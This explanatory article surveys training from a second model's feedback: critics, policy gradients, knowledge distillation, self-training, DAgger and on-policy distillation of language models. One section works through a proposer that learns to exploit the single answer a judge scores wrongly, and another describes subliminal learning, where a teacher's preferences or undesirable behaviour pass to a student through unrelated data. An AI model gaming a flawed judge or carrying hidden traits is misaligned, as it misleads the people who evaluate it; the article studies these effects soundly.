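# Teacher-student and generator-critic training loops, and their descendants in reinforcement learning from feedback

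## What a teacher, a critic and a judge each give the model they train

In many machine-learning systems, a model learns from a second component that assesses its outputs. A small neural network can learn this way from the answers of a large one, an image generator from a detector of fakes, and a chatbot from a program that imitates human raters. The methods differ in what information the assessor has about the right answer, what it passes back, and whether it keeps learning while the model changes. They share the weakness that training fits the model to the assessor, so the model tends to pick up any way the assessor departs from what the designers wanted.

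*Punish/Reward* (Widrow, Gupta and Maitra, 1973) describes an early example, in which an adaptive threshold element learned to play blackjack. The element adds up its inputs using adjustable weights and makes one of two decisions, depending on whether the sum exceeds a threshold. It started with no knowledge of the game or its object. After each win, the researchers "rewarded" its decisions by adjusting the weights as though each one had been correct. After each loss, they "punished" its decisions by adjusting the weights as though the opposite decision had been correct each time. The element ended up playing nearly as well as the optimal strategy that the mathematician Edward Thorp had worked out.

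Widrow and colleagues called their scheme "learning with a critic" to distinguish it from "learning with a teacher", in which a teacher would tell the element, hand by hand, whether to take another card. The result of a game shows only how well a whole series of decisions turned out, so a sound decision in a losing game is punished along with the rest. The scheme can still work because a sound decision turns up in more wins than its alternative does, and the difference adds up over many games. It also depends on there being only two options, so that when one is wrong the other must be right, whereas ruling out one of three would still leave two candidates.

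Here, the *proposer* is the model that produces the outputs, and a *judge* is any component whose verdict trains it. A *teacher* is a judge that supplies the right answer, or a full set of probabilities over the possible answers. The meaning of *critic* has narrowed since 1973. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards instead of worked examples, the word now usually means a model that estimates how much reward is still to come but does not define that reward. In the blackjack experiment, the judge was the outcome of the game.

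### What the judge passes back

Suppose a proposer has to name the capital of Australia. It assigns a probability of 0.3 to Canberra, 0.5 to Sydney and 0.2 to Melbourne, and outputs "Sydney". The judge can send back a target distribution, a gradient or a score.

A **target distribution** gives the probabilities the model should have assigned, such as 0.7 for Canberra, 0.2 for Sydney and 0.1 for Melbourne. Distillation uses this signal to train a small model on a larger model's output probabilities. An ordinary correct answer is the special case in which Canberra gets 1 and the others get 0.

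A **gradient through the judge** measures how the verdict would change if the output changed slightly. The judge has to be a differentiable function, such as a neural network, and the output has to be something that can change slightly, like the pixels of an image but unlike the word "Sydney". If the judge reads the three cities' probabilities instead of the word, its slopes might be +0.8 for Canberra, −0.4 for Sydney and −0.1 for Melbourne. Moving 0.01 of probability from Sydney to Canberra would then raise the verdict by about 0.012. The chain rule of calculus carries these slopes back to the proposer's weights. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) train an image generator this way, through a network that tries to distinguish its images from real ones. The slopes hold only near the current output, and any error in the judge's slopes becomes an error in the proposer's update.

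A **score** is a single number that rates the output the proposer produced. If the proposer names Sydney as the capital of Australia, it gets a 0, but the score doesn't include the correct answer, Canberra. Reward models, which developers train on people's comparisons of outputs, return scores, and the result of a blackjack game also serves as one.

The score carries the least information of the three, but it is often the only signal available. People can supply examples for tasks they perform easily, even when they can't explain how they do them. Barto and Dietterich, in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, contrast these with tasks that almost nobody can do well but that people can evaluate, such as playing master-level chess or running a national power grid. They compare learning from scores to walking around with a mobile phone and watching the signal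 indicator. Each reading gives the signal strength at the current spot, but not which direction to walk. It also can't show that the spot is the best one, because that requires trying worse spots for comparison. Any task with known answers can become a scoring task if smaller errors earn larger rewards, but Barto and Dietterich argue that there is no general way to turn a scoring task into one with known answers.

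### Measuring the distance to a teacher

With a target distribution in hand, training needs a number for how far off the proposer is. The usual choice is *cross-entropy*. Write p for the teacher's probabilities and q for the proposer's:

H(p, q) = −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ

For the Australian example, the loss is −(0.7 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.5 + 0.1 ln 0.2), or about 1.14. The proposer's loss is greatest where the teacher assigns high probability and the proposer assigns low probability.

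Even a perfect copy would not bring this figure to zero, because the teacher is itself uncertain. The cross-entropy of p with itself is 0.80. Subtracting that leaves the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler), which is zero only when the two distributions agree:

KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The divergence here is 0.34. The teacher's entropy, 0.80, is constant as long as the teacher stays fixed, so minimising the cross-entropy is the same as minimising the divergence.

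A typical network computes one number, a *logit*, for each outcome, and turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. A small gradient-descent step on the cross-entropy changes each logit in proportion to p − q, which is +0.4 for Canberra, −0.3 for Sydney and −0.1 for Melbourne. One comparison with the teacher therefore moves every logit in the right direction, including those of the two outcomes that the proposer didn't output.

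KL divergence is not symmetric, so the order of the two distributions matters when the proposer is too limited to match its target exactly. For example, a teacher driving a car towards an obstacle in the middle of the road might steer left or right with probability 0.495 each and go straight on with probability 0.01. A limited proposer might only be able to choose all three directions with equal probability, or steer left with probability 0.98 and take each of the other two with probability 0.01.

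| | Even spread (⅓ each) | Settled on the left (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| KL(p‖q), teacher first | 0.36 | 1.59 |
| KL(q‖p), proposer first | 0.91 | 0.63 |

With the teacher first, the teacher's probabilities weight the sum, so the divergence is large when the proposer neglects something the teacher often does. The even spread scores best, although it drives into the obstacle a third of the time. With the proposer first, the proposer's probabilities are the weights, and the divergence is large when the proposer does things the teacher avoids. The best proposer then turns left and almost never turns right. Statisticians call the peaks of a distribution its *modes*, and describe the teacher-first order as mode-covering and the proposer-first order as mode-seeking. Mode-seeking is plainly better for a driver, but losing a mode is a fault in an image generator that should reproduce the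 full variety of its training pictures. If the proposer were flexible enough to match the teacher exactly, both divergences would fall to zero, and the order would not affect where training ends.

### Learning from a score alone

A score comes with no target and no slopes, so the proposer has to vary its own outputs and see what happens. The basic method is the *policy gradient* (a *policy* is the proposer seen as a probability distribution over its possible actions). Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave the rule its standard form and the name REINFORCE. After drawing an output y and receiving a score r, change each weight w by

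Δw = α (r − b) ∂ ln q(y) / ∂w

Here α is a small step size and b is a *baseline*, a reference level for the score. The last factor is the direction of weight change that makes the sampled output more likely. The weights move in that direction if the score is above the baseline and in the opposite direction if it is below.

Williams proved that if all the weights share one step size, α, the average of these updates equals α times the gradient of the expected score. On average, the updates therefore move the proposer towards higher expected scores, without needing access to the judge's internals. The proof requires that the baseline not depend on the output just drawn, though it may depend on the input. Subtracting such a baseline doesn't change the average update, because the output probabilities always sum to 1 and so the baseline's contributions average to zero.

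In the earlier Australia example, suppose Canberra scores 1 and the other two cities score 0. The baseline is the proposer's expected score, 0.3, and α is 1. The table shows the change in each logit for every output the proposer might draw.

| Output drawn | Probability | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.3 | +0.49 | −0.35 | −0.14 |
| Sydney | 0.5 | +0.09 | −0.15 | +0.06 |
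| Melbourne | 0.2 | +0.09 | +0.15 | −0.24 |
| Average | | +0.21 | −0.15 | −0.06 |

The averages are right, but individual rows are often wrong. When the proposer draws Sydney, the low score raises the probability of Melbourne as well as Canberra, because a score of 0 on Sydney gives no information about which of the two is better. The model can only learn to separate them over repeated draws.

With a baseline of zero, the average updates are the same, but a draw of Sydney or Melbourne now produces no update, and a draw of Canberra produces the larger step of +0.7, −0.5 and −0.2. The total variance of the updates is 0.164, compared with 0.079 when the baseline is 0.3. Williams had no analytical grounds for preferring one baseline to another and reported only a general belief that comparing each score with an estimate of the expected score works better. One estimate he described is a running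 average of past scores. Another is a prediction that depends on the current input, an idea close to actor-critic methods, which train a second network to make the prediction.

That larger step with the zero baseline is the same cross-entropy step that the model would take if a teacher gave "Canberra" as the answer. A reward of 1 therefore treats the proposer's own output as the correct answer, which is how the blackjack experiment defined reward in 1973. Williams also covered delayed results. If a single score arrives after a whole episode, the rule adds up the directions for every step and multiplies the sum by the same r − b. Every decision in the episode then gets the same credit, whether or not it affected the score.

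### Whose outputs, and whose idea of good

This basic form of policy gradient needs outputs sampled from the current proposer, which makes the training *on-policy*. Training is *off-policy* when the outputs come from another source, such as a teacher, a record of human behaviour or an older version of the proposer. The two orders of KL divergence differ in the same way, since KL(p‖q) is an average over the teacher's outputs and KL(q‖p) is an average over the proposer's.

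Barto and Dietterich use a learner that copies a human driver to show what can go wrong off-policy. The training examples contain only the positions that a good driver gets into. Sooner or later the learner makes a small error that puts its right-hand wheels on the edge of the highway, and another error takes them off the road. The examples don't show how to get back, because the human never drove there. A learner that is 99.99% correct on the human's positions can therefore still crash. A learner that drives for itself and is penalized for crashing learns about those positions, and may discover that it is wise to keep away from the edge. Such a learner can even surpass human experts. After studying TD-Gammon, a program that had learned by reinforcement, experts changed how they played certain backgammon positions.

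Barto and Dietterich's conclusion that supervised learning can't solve such problems "even with a perfect teacher" seems too strong. Their argument applies to a teacher who labels only the positions that the teacher visits. A teacher who named the right action wherever the learner ended up would overcome much of the difficulty.

The crash also matters because it is *ground truth*, meaning information about the real goal that does not come from the judge. Other examples are real data, rewards from the environment, labels from people and answers that someone has checked. In blackjack the verdict and the ground truth are the same event. When the judge is a model, they are separate, so every output has two scores: the *proxy score*, which the judge gives it, and the *true score*, which is how good it is by the real goal.

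A judge can be inaccurate and still useful. Barto and Dietterich point out that a poor approximation of the reward is good enough for finding the best option, provided it is highest for the same option. A more worrying case is a judge that is accurate on most answers but scores a wrong one highest. Suppose the true scores are again 1 for Canberra and 0 for Sydney and Melbourne. One judge gives 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4. It is off by 0.4 on every answer, yet training against it leads to Canberra. Another gives 1, 0 and 1.2, and is wrong only about Melbourne. If the proposer starts out answering Canberra 40% of the time, Sydney 59% and Melbourne 1%, this second judge is off by just 0.012 on average and would look excellent in a test on the proposer's outputs. After enough training against it, the proposer answers Melbourne nearly every time. The judge's average score rises from 0.41 to almost 1.2, while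 the average true score falls from 0.40 to almost 0.

The judge stayed the same while the proposer changed and moved its outputs to the one place where the judge was wrong. For every training loop of this kind, we should therefore ask where ground truth enters and whether the judge receives more of it as the proposer changes. In blackjack, ground truth enters at the end of every game, and each new game tests the current strategy. For the copied driver, it enters with the recorded examples, and no more arrives once the car leaves the road.

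## Matching a teacher's output probabilities

Distillation began as a way to make accurate models small and fast enough to use. The best classifiers of the early 2000s were often ensembles, which combined the predictions of hundreds or thousands of separately trained models. In *Model compression*, Buciluǎ, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) noted that ensembles this large needed too much storage for a handheld organiser and too much computation for a hearing aid, and proposed compressing an ensemble into a smaller, faster model. The ensemble acts as the teacher and the small model as the student. Because the teacher can label any input, the student can learn from examples that no person has labelled.

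Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its name and usual form. They argued that much of what a classifier has learned lies in the probabilities it gives to wrong answers. For example, a photograph of a BMW has a small chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck and a far smaller chance of being mistaken for a carrot. The teacher's full set of probabilities, its *soft targets*, includes this difference, which is missing from the label "BMW".

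However, these probabilities can be too small to have much effect on training. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a teacher that assigns one handwritten 2 a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7. For another 2, these figures might be reversed. The difference shows which 2s look like 3s, but cross-entropy weights each term by the teacher's probability, so terms this small barely change the loss.

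### Temperature

Their remedy was to divide every logit by a number T, the *temperature*, before turning the logits into probabilities:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose the teacher's logits for three outcomes are 5, 2 and 0. At T = 1 the probabilities are about 0.95, 0.05 and 0.01. At T = 4 they are about 0.57, 0.27 and 0.16. The order is the same, but the two less likely outcomes now make up a large part of the target.

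During training, the teacher and the student both use the raised temperature. If the correct labels are available, a second term compares the student with them at the ordinary temperature of 1:

L = (1 − λ) H(y, q₁) + λ T² H(p_T, q_T)

Here y puts probability 1 on the correct label, p_T and q_T are the softened probabilities of teacher and student, q₁ is the student's ordinary output, and λ sets the balance. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results by weighting the labels considerably less than the soft targets. A small student usually can't match the teacher exactly, and they found that erring towards the correct answer helps. After training, the student runs at T = 1.

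The factor T² is there because raising the temperature shrinks the gradient. Write z for the student's logits and v for the teacher's. The gradient of the soft cross-entropy with respect to one logit is (qᵢ − pᵢ)/T. When T is large compared with the logits, exp(z/T) is close to 1 + z/T. Adding a constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so we can assume that each model's logits average zero. The N exponentials then sum to about N, which makes qᵢ about (1 + zᵢ/T)/N and pᵢ about (1 + vᵢ/T)/N. Substituting these gives

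(qᵢ − pᵢ)/T ≈ (zᵢ − vᵢ)/(N T²)

Apart from a constant factor, this is the gradient of ½(zᵢ − vᵢ)², half the squared difference between the two logits. According to Hinton and colleagues, Caruana's group had trained students on that squared difference, so the group's method is the high-temperature limit of distillation.

The table shows what the limit changes for the same teacher and a student whose three logits start equal. Each entry is the negative gradient of the loss with respect to one of the student's logits, multiplied by T².

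| Temperature | Teacher's logit 5 | Teacher's logit 2 | Teacher's logit 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.61 | −0.29 | −0.33 |
| 4 | +0.94 | −0.26 | −0.68 |
| 20 | +0.91 | −0.14 | −0.77 |
| Limit | +0.89 | −0.11 | −0.78 |

At T = 1 the update is nearly the same for the second and third outcomes, although the teacher's logits for them are 2 apart. At high temperatures the update reflects the full differences between logits. This isn't always an advantage, because the teacher's training barely constrains its very negative logits, so they may be mostly noise. At a low temperature, they have little effect on the update.

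### What soft targets carried over

Hinton and colleagues first tested the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained a teacher with two hidden layers of 1,200 units on all 60,000 training images, using strong regularisation (measures that stop a network from memorising its examples) and shifting the images by up to two pixels. The teacher made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network with two hidden layers of 800 units and no regularisation made 146, but only 74 when it was also trained to match the teacher's soft targets at T = 20. The smaller network had apparently picked up some of what the teacher learned from shifted images, although its own training images were not shifted.

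They then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student made 206 errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes in the test set. Most of the errors occurred because a single number, the student's bias towards answering "3", was much too low. After the researchers raised it by 3.5, the student made 109 errors and got 98.6% of the threes right. They chose 3.5 because it gave the best overall performance on the test set, which makes the result look slightly better than it is. Even so, the student could only have learned the shape of a 3 from the probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" on images of other digits.

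The best temperature depended on the student's size. With 300 or more units per layer, every temperature above 8 gave similar results. With only 30 units, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked significantly better than anything higher or lower, which suggests that a very small student does better without the most negative logits.

For a larger test, the researchers used a speech-recognition network with about 85 million parameters, a slightly outdated version of the one in Android's voice search. It assigned each short slice of sound one of 14,000 labels. The researchers trained ten copies from different random starting weights on 2,000 hours of speech, averaged their predictions, and distilled the average into one network of the same size.

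| System | Slices labelled correctly | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| One network, ordinary training | 58.9% | 10.9% |
| Average of ten networks | 61.1% | 10.7% |
| One distilled network | 60.8% | 10.7% |

The distilled network kept more than 80% of the ensemble's gain in accuracy at labelling slices. Soft targets helped more when data was scarce. When the network trained on 3% of the examples with ordinary labels, its accuracy peaked at 44.5% and then fell sharply. With soft targets on the same 3%, it settled at 57.0%. However, the soft targets came from a model trained on the whole data set, so the student still learned indirectly from the labels of the other 97%.

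### Distilling actions and text

*Policy Distillation* (Rusu et al., 2015) applied the method to agents that play Atari games. The teachers were deep Q-networks, which estimate the total future reward that would follow each joystick action. The student learned from screens recorded during the teacher's play, with the teacher's estimates treated as logits.

The researchers sharpened the teacher's targets instead of softening them, because one move rarely changes the total score by much. The teacher's estimates for three moves might be 10.05, 10.02 and 10.00. At T = 1 these become probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, which give the student almost no guidance. At the temperature the researchers used, 0.01, they become 0.95, 0.05 and 0.01. Much smaller students played about as well as their teachers, and one student could learn several games from several teachers.

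A language model produces a sentence one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a student can match the teacher's probabilities at each position. Matching the teacher's distribution over whole sentences is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of just 20 tokens. In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016), Kim and Rush approximated that distribution with a single output. Their teacher, a translation model, searched for its most probable translation of each training sentence, and the student trained on these translations as though they were correct.

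This discards the soft targets, but the search gives the student only one translation of each sentence to learn. A sentence usually has many good translations, and a small student that tries to cover them all may blend them, like the driver who spreads its probability over left, right and straight on. Training is still off-policy, so the student gets no practice in recovering from its own mistakes.

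Sequence-level distillation also needs only the teacher's text, so it works when the teacher and student have different vocabularies or when the teacher is available only through a paid service. Adversarial distillation, which trains a discriminator to tell the student's text from the teacher's, can work from text alone too. In January 2025, the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek released six smaller models that it had trained on the output of its reasoning model R1. But the text a teacher produces covers only part of what the teacher can do. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues found that models trained on ChatGPT's answers copied its style but not its factual accuracy, and closed little of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the training answers did not cover.

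### Teachers made from the student

When labelled examples are scarce and no better model exists, the student can train on its own predictions. In the simplest version, which Lee described in *Pseudo-Label* (2013), the student trains on each unlabelled image as if the class it predicts to be most probable were the correct label.

Training on pseudo-labels can reinforce a model's mistakes. Suppose a model gives a picture of a dog probabilities of 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog". The pseudo-label is then "cat", with probability 1. If each update moves the two logits by the full difference between target and prediction, the probability of "cat" rises from 0.60 to 0.77 after one step and to 0.84 after two. Nothing in the loop indicates that the animal is a dog. The error can also spread to pictures of similar dogs, since the same weights handle them.

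Rounding 0.6 up to 1 causes the escalation. If the model used its own unrounded probabilities as targets, p − q would be zero and the model would not change. A teacher made from the student is therefore useful only if it differs from the student in some helpful way. The difference usually comes from averaging or noise.

Tarvainen and Valpola used both in *Mean teachers are better role models* (2017). Their teacher has the same architecture as the student, and its weights are a running average of the student's:

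θ_teacher ← a θ_teacher + (1 − a) θ_student

With a = 0.99, one bad update to the student moves the teacher only 1% as far, so the next targets pull the student back. If the student stayed in its new position, the teacher would cover 63% of the distance within 100 steps. Averaging therefore filters out errors that vary from batch to batch, but only delays a consistent error.

The noise consists of random distortions of the image and random changes inside the network. Student and teacher process different noisy versions of the same picture, and training penalises any difference between their predictions, which pushes the model to give similar answers for slight variations of a picture. An isolated wrong label can then be outweighed by right answers on similar pictures, some of which people have labelled. If the model is wrong about a whole group of similar pictures, the same penalty should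 make its errors more consistent across the group.

Xie, Luong and colleagues applied the idea at a larger scale in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (2019). ImageNet is a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, and was the usual benchmark for image recognition at the time. A teacher trained on ImageNet labelled 300 million further images, with no noise added. The researchers discarded images on which the teacher had low confidence, which helps only if the teacher's more confident labels are also more accurate. A student at least as large as the teacher then learned from the real and machine-made labels together, under heavy noise, and became the teacher for another round. The method reached 88.4% accuracy, two percentage points above the previous best. In all three methods, the labelled examples are the only source of ground truth.

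### Students that could match the teacher but don't

In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues tested whether a student with enough capacity ends up as a copy of its teacher. They used students with the same architecture as the teacher, so a perfect copy was possible. They measured *fidelity*, the share of images on which the two models give the same top answer, separately from accuracy.

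As expected, a small network trained on handwritten digits agreed with its teacher over 99% of the time. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, agreement on test images stayed below 80%, even after the researchers added 50,000 synthetic images to the training set. Raising fidelity on CIFAR-100 also lowered accuracy, because the less faithful students had been more accurate than their teacher. Higher fidelity went with higher accuracy when the teacher was an ensemble of three networks, which made it considerably more accurate than the student.

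In these experiments, students often failed to match the teacher even on the images used for distillation, so a shortage of teacher labels can't be the whole explanation. In a simplified version, agreement on the training images rose only from 79% after 300 passes through the data to 83% after 5,000. The researchers then started the student from a mix of random weights and the teacher's final weights. Training stalled in a poor solution when the teacher's weights made up 25% or less of the mix, but reached nearly 100% agreement when they made up 37.5%. A good solution therefore existed, but gradient descent couldn't find it when the student started too far from the teacher's weights.

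The older account, in which the student simply receives the teacher's knowledge, therefore seems wrong for networks like these. Distillation often improves the student, but this isn't evidence that the student has become a copy of the teacher. Tests of a teacher's safety or reliability don't carry over to its student.

### Stronger teachers that make worse students

In *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation*, Cho and Hariharan (2019) trained the same small network, ResNet18, on ImageNet with teachers of increasing size, and found that more accurate teachers produced less accurate students.

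| Teacher | Teacher's error | Student's error | Change from having no teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.24% | – |
| ResNet18 | 30.24% | 30.57% | +0.33 points |
| ResNet34 | 26.70% | 30.79% | +0.55 points |
| ResNet50 | 23.85% | 30.95% | +0.71 points |

The student performed slightly worse with every teacher than with ordinary training, and worst with the best teacher. Raising the temperature to 20, which spreads a teacher's probabilities more evenly across the classes, made no visible difference. This is evidence against one possible explanation, that a very accurate teacher is so confident that its soft targets are little more than labels. On CIFAR-10, a simpler set of photographs, students of the largest teachers also disagreed with their teachers more often than students of smaller ones did. Cho and Hariharan concluded that the small student could not represent the large teacher's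 solution, an effect now known as the *capacity gap*.

Distilling in steps, from a large network to a medium one to a small one, did not help, but stopping distillation early did. When the researchers stopped it partway through and finished training on labels alone, the student's error fell to between 29.0% and 29.4% with the same three teachers. Stopping the teacher's training early brought a further small gain with the larger teachers. A ResNet50 stopped after 35 passes gave a student error of 29.05%, compared with 29.35% when fully trained. *Distillation ≈ Early Stopping?* (2019) reports a similar result on CIFAR-100, where the best of five teachers was one stopped after 80 of 200 passes, although the teacher showed no sign of overfitting. One explanation, from *Knowledge Distillation in Wide Neural Networks* (2020), is that networks learn the broad features of a function before its fine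 detail, so a half-trained teacher provides a simpler target.

The question returned at a much larger scale with language models, because developers now use distillation in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) sought a rule for the best teacher size for any size of student. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. They found that the teacher's size matters only through its cross-entropy, a measure of how well it predicts text, so two teachers of different sizes with the same cross-entropy produce equally good students.

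In their formula, the student's loss is the teacher's loss plus a penalty for imperfect imitation. As the teacher improves, its loss falls but the penalty grows, because a better teacher is harder to imitate. Beyond some point, the penalty grows faster than the teacher's loss falls, and the student gets worse. That point depends on how well the student would have learned from the data without a teacher, which depends on the student's size and how much training it gets. This evidence suggests that the capacity gap reported in 2019 is a special case of a gap in learning ability.

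Busbridge and colleagues also found that, with enough data or computation, ordinary training always matches distillation. If a developer needs only one model and would have to train the teacher first, ordinary training gives a better result for the same total computation. Distillation is the better choice when the teacher already exists or will serve several students, and when the student's training budget is below a threshold that rises with the student's size. The best temperature in these experiments was 1, and using the teacher's probabilities alone worked about as well as the best mixture with real text. The 2015 advice to soften the targets and add some labels thus doesn't seem to apply to language-model pretraining.

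### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subliminal Learning* that a student can pick up a teacher's preference from data that doesn't mention it. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the standard experiment. A language model receives an instruction such as "You love owls" and then continues short sequences of numbers. A student that starts from the same base model trains on those numbers without the instruction, and afterwards often shows a preference for owls. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the result to models that process images, and notes that undesirable behaviour can pass on in the same way.

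In an earlier privacy study, *Students Parrot Their Teachers* (2023), Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues had already found information travelling in this kind of way. They could tell with 73% accuracy whether a picture of a red parrot had been in a teacher's training set from predictions on ten other images alone, eight of which did not show birds. Several of the images had similar red hues, and training on the parrot had slightly raised the probability the model gave to their being birds. Higher temperatures increased the leak, as one would expect if it is carried by small probabilities, the same kind of signal from which Hinton's student learned to recognise a 3.

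Cloud and colleagues attributed their result to the starting point that the teacher and student share. In a simplified version of their argument, the teacher's weights differ from the base model's by a small change Δ, which produces the preference for owls. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the base model's by about g·Δ, where g is the gradient of that output with respect to the weights. A student that starts at the base weights and takes a small step towards the teacher's output, with step size ε, moves by ε(g·Δ)g. The component of this move along Δ is proportional to (g·Δ)², which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on any input, even one unrelated to owls, therefore moves the student's weights towards the teacher's or at right angles to that direction.

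The argument doesn't hold if the student starts from different weights, and Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between independently initialised models. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) have since shown, in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, that transfer doesn't require shared initialisation. They used small base models from the Pythia and OLMo families, varied one shared property at a time, and compared each student with controls trained on numbers from an unbiased model.

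When the teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students gave the target animal a higher probability than any control did, and the median gain among them was 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and saw their training data in a different order, the share was 19% and the median gain 0.8 points, though one student gained 61. Shared starting weights explain only part of that difference. Pythia models with the same starting weights but a different data order reached 47% and 6.0 points. OLMo models with the same starting weights but different training data reached 37% and 2.1 points, about the same as OLMo models that shared neither. Transfer also occurred between Pythia and OLMo models, which have different architectures. Transfer through numbers is much stronger and more reliable when teacher and student are the same model, but using a different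 base model doesn't always prevent it. The strongest effects between different Pythia models often appeared after long training that also damaged the student's language ability, so the effects may be weaker in practical systems.

Using different base models gave even less protection when the student learned from the teacher's full probabilities on ordinary text. The teacher's animal preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, and sharing a base model did not consistently increase the transfer. The researchers had screened the text for the animal's name and related words, but the student still learned from the teacher's probabilities for those words. Also removing animal names from the loss cut the transfer sharply but did not eliminate it when teacher and student shared a base model.

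These findings seem to conflict with those of Stanton and colleagues, whose students agreed with the teacher on 77% of test images whether or not they started from the teacher's initial weights. The results probably differ because Stanton's teachers had trained all the way from random weights, whereas an owl-preferring teacher is a slight modification of a model that the student already matches almost everywhere.

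Testing a teacher's behaviour doesn't show how much of its bias a student will pick up, either. Tang and colleagues gave some teachers a preference for an animal by training them on documents about it. When the statements of preference came at the beginning of each document instead of the end, the teachers were about as biased, but their students acquired substantially less of the bias.

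## A teacher that grades the student's own outputs

Ordinary distillation trains a student on inputs someone else chose. This matters little for an image classifier, because its answer to one photograph doesn't affect which photograph comes next. But a language model chooses each token based on the ones it has already produced, so one odd word changes all its later inputs. A student trained only on the teacher's text may then have to continue text unlike anything in its training data, just as the driver who copied a human ended up at the edge of the road with no example of how to get back.

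Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain how quickly such errors can compound. Suppose a learner disagrees with an expert at a rate of ε in situations the expert encounters, then acts on its own for T steps. If it never recovers from its first mistake, its expected number of mistakes grows roughly with T²ε. Without recovery, a driver who is right 99.99% of the time while on course would make about 48 mistakes in 1,000 decisions and 187 in 2,000. If the driver returned to course immediately after each mistake, the expected figures would be 0.1 and 0.2.

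Their remedy, *DAgger* (short for Dataset Aggregation), has the expert label the situations that the learner gets into:

1. Record the expert at work, and train a first learner to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation.
2. Let the learner act, and record where it ends up.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new learner on the whole collection, and return to step 2.

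After the last round, the researchers keep the learner that does best on validation data. In early rounds, the expert can also take control part of the time, because a poor learner gets into situations that a better one would never meet.

If each step costs between 0 and 1, the two methods have these upper limits on the learner's total cost beyond the expert's:

Plain imitation: T²ε

DAgger: uTε_N + a constant

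Here ε_N is the lowest average error any single learner could achieve on the situations from all N rounds. The factor u is the most one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. When the expert can recover within a few steps, u stays small and the limit grows in proportion to T. If a wrong turn sends the car over a cliff, u grows with T, and DAgger's guarantee is no better than plain imitation's. The proof also assumes enough rounds (roughly in proportion to uT), unlimited driving in each round, and a strongly convex loss, which has a single lowest point. Neural networks don't generally have such a loss, so the theorem motivates the method for language models but doesn't guarantee that it works. In experiments on a racing game and Super Mario Bros., DAgger did better than earlier imitation methods.

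### The teacher reads the student's text

*On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to text. In its method, *generalised knowledge distillation*, the student writes an answer to a prompt. The teacher then computes its own next-token probabilities at every position in that answer, including positions that follow a mistake, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. A setting between 0 and 1 controls how often the student trains on its own answers instead of answers from a fixed dataset.

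The teacher doesn't have to write anything, so it can assess a whole answer in a single pass. Its feedback isn't much use until the student can write passable text, so the researchers started with students already trained on example answers.

The experiments used T5 language models, with a teacher of about 3 billion parameters and students of 77 million to 800 million. Averaged over the student sizes, on-policy distillation improved the starting student 2.1 times as much as the older distillation methods did for summarisation, 1.7 times as much for translation and 1.9 times as much for arithmetic problems.

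These gains came from training on the student's own text, and didn't depend on switching to the mode-seeking order of KL divergence. Papers on language models call the teacher-first order KL(p‖q) the *forward* divergence and the student-first order KL(q‖p) the *reverse* divergence. Agarwal and colleagues got the summarisation and arithmetic results with the forward divergence, computed at each position of the student's text. Moving towards the reverse divergence made the outputs less varied and often better, but the best divergence depended on the task.

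### Reverse divergence as a reward

In the same year, Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *MiniLLM*, trained students on the reverse divergence between whole answers. They wanted to avoid the mode-covering behaviour of the forward order, which can lead a small student to write text the teacher would almost never produce. For a given prompt, write p(y) for the teacher's probability of a whole answer y and q(y) for the student's:

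KL(q‖p) = E[ln q(y) − ln p(y)], with y drawn from q

Changing the student's weights affects this average in two ways. It changes how often each answer turns up, and it changes ln q(y) inside the brackets. The second effect contributes the average of ∇ln q(y), which is zero because the probabilities of all answers always sum to 1. Only the first is left, so the direction that reduces the divergence is

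−∇KL(q‖p) = E[(ln p(y) − ln q(y)) ∇ln q(y)]

This is Williams's policy gradient with a baseline of zero and a score of ln p(y) − ln q(y). The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the score is a sum of one reward per token:

rₜ = ln p(yₜ | earlier text) − ln q(yₜ | earlier text)

Suppose the student gives a token a probability of 0.4, the teacher gives it 0.05, and the student draws it. The reward is ln(0.05/0.4), or about −2.1, and the update makes the token less likely. Suppose the only other token has a probability of 0.6 under the student and 0.95 under the teacher. If the student draws that one instead, the reward is about +0.46, and the update makes it more likely. Either draw therefore moves the student towards the teacher. The rewards shrink as the two models' probabilities get closer, and reach zero when they match.

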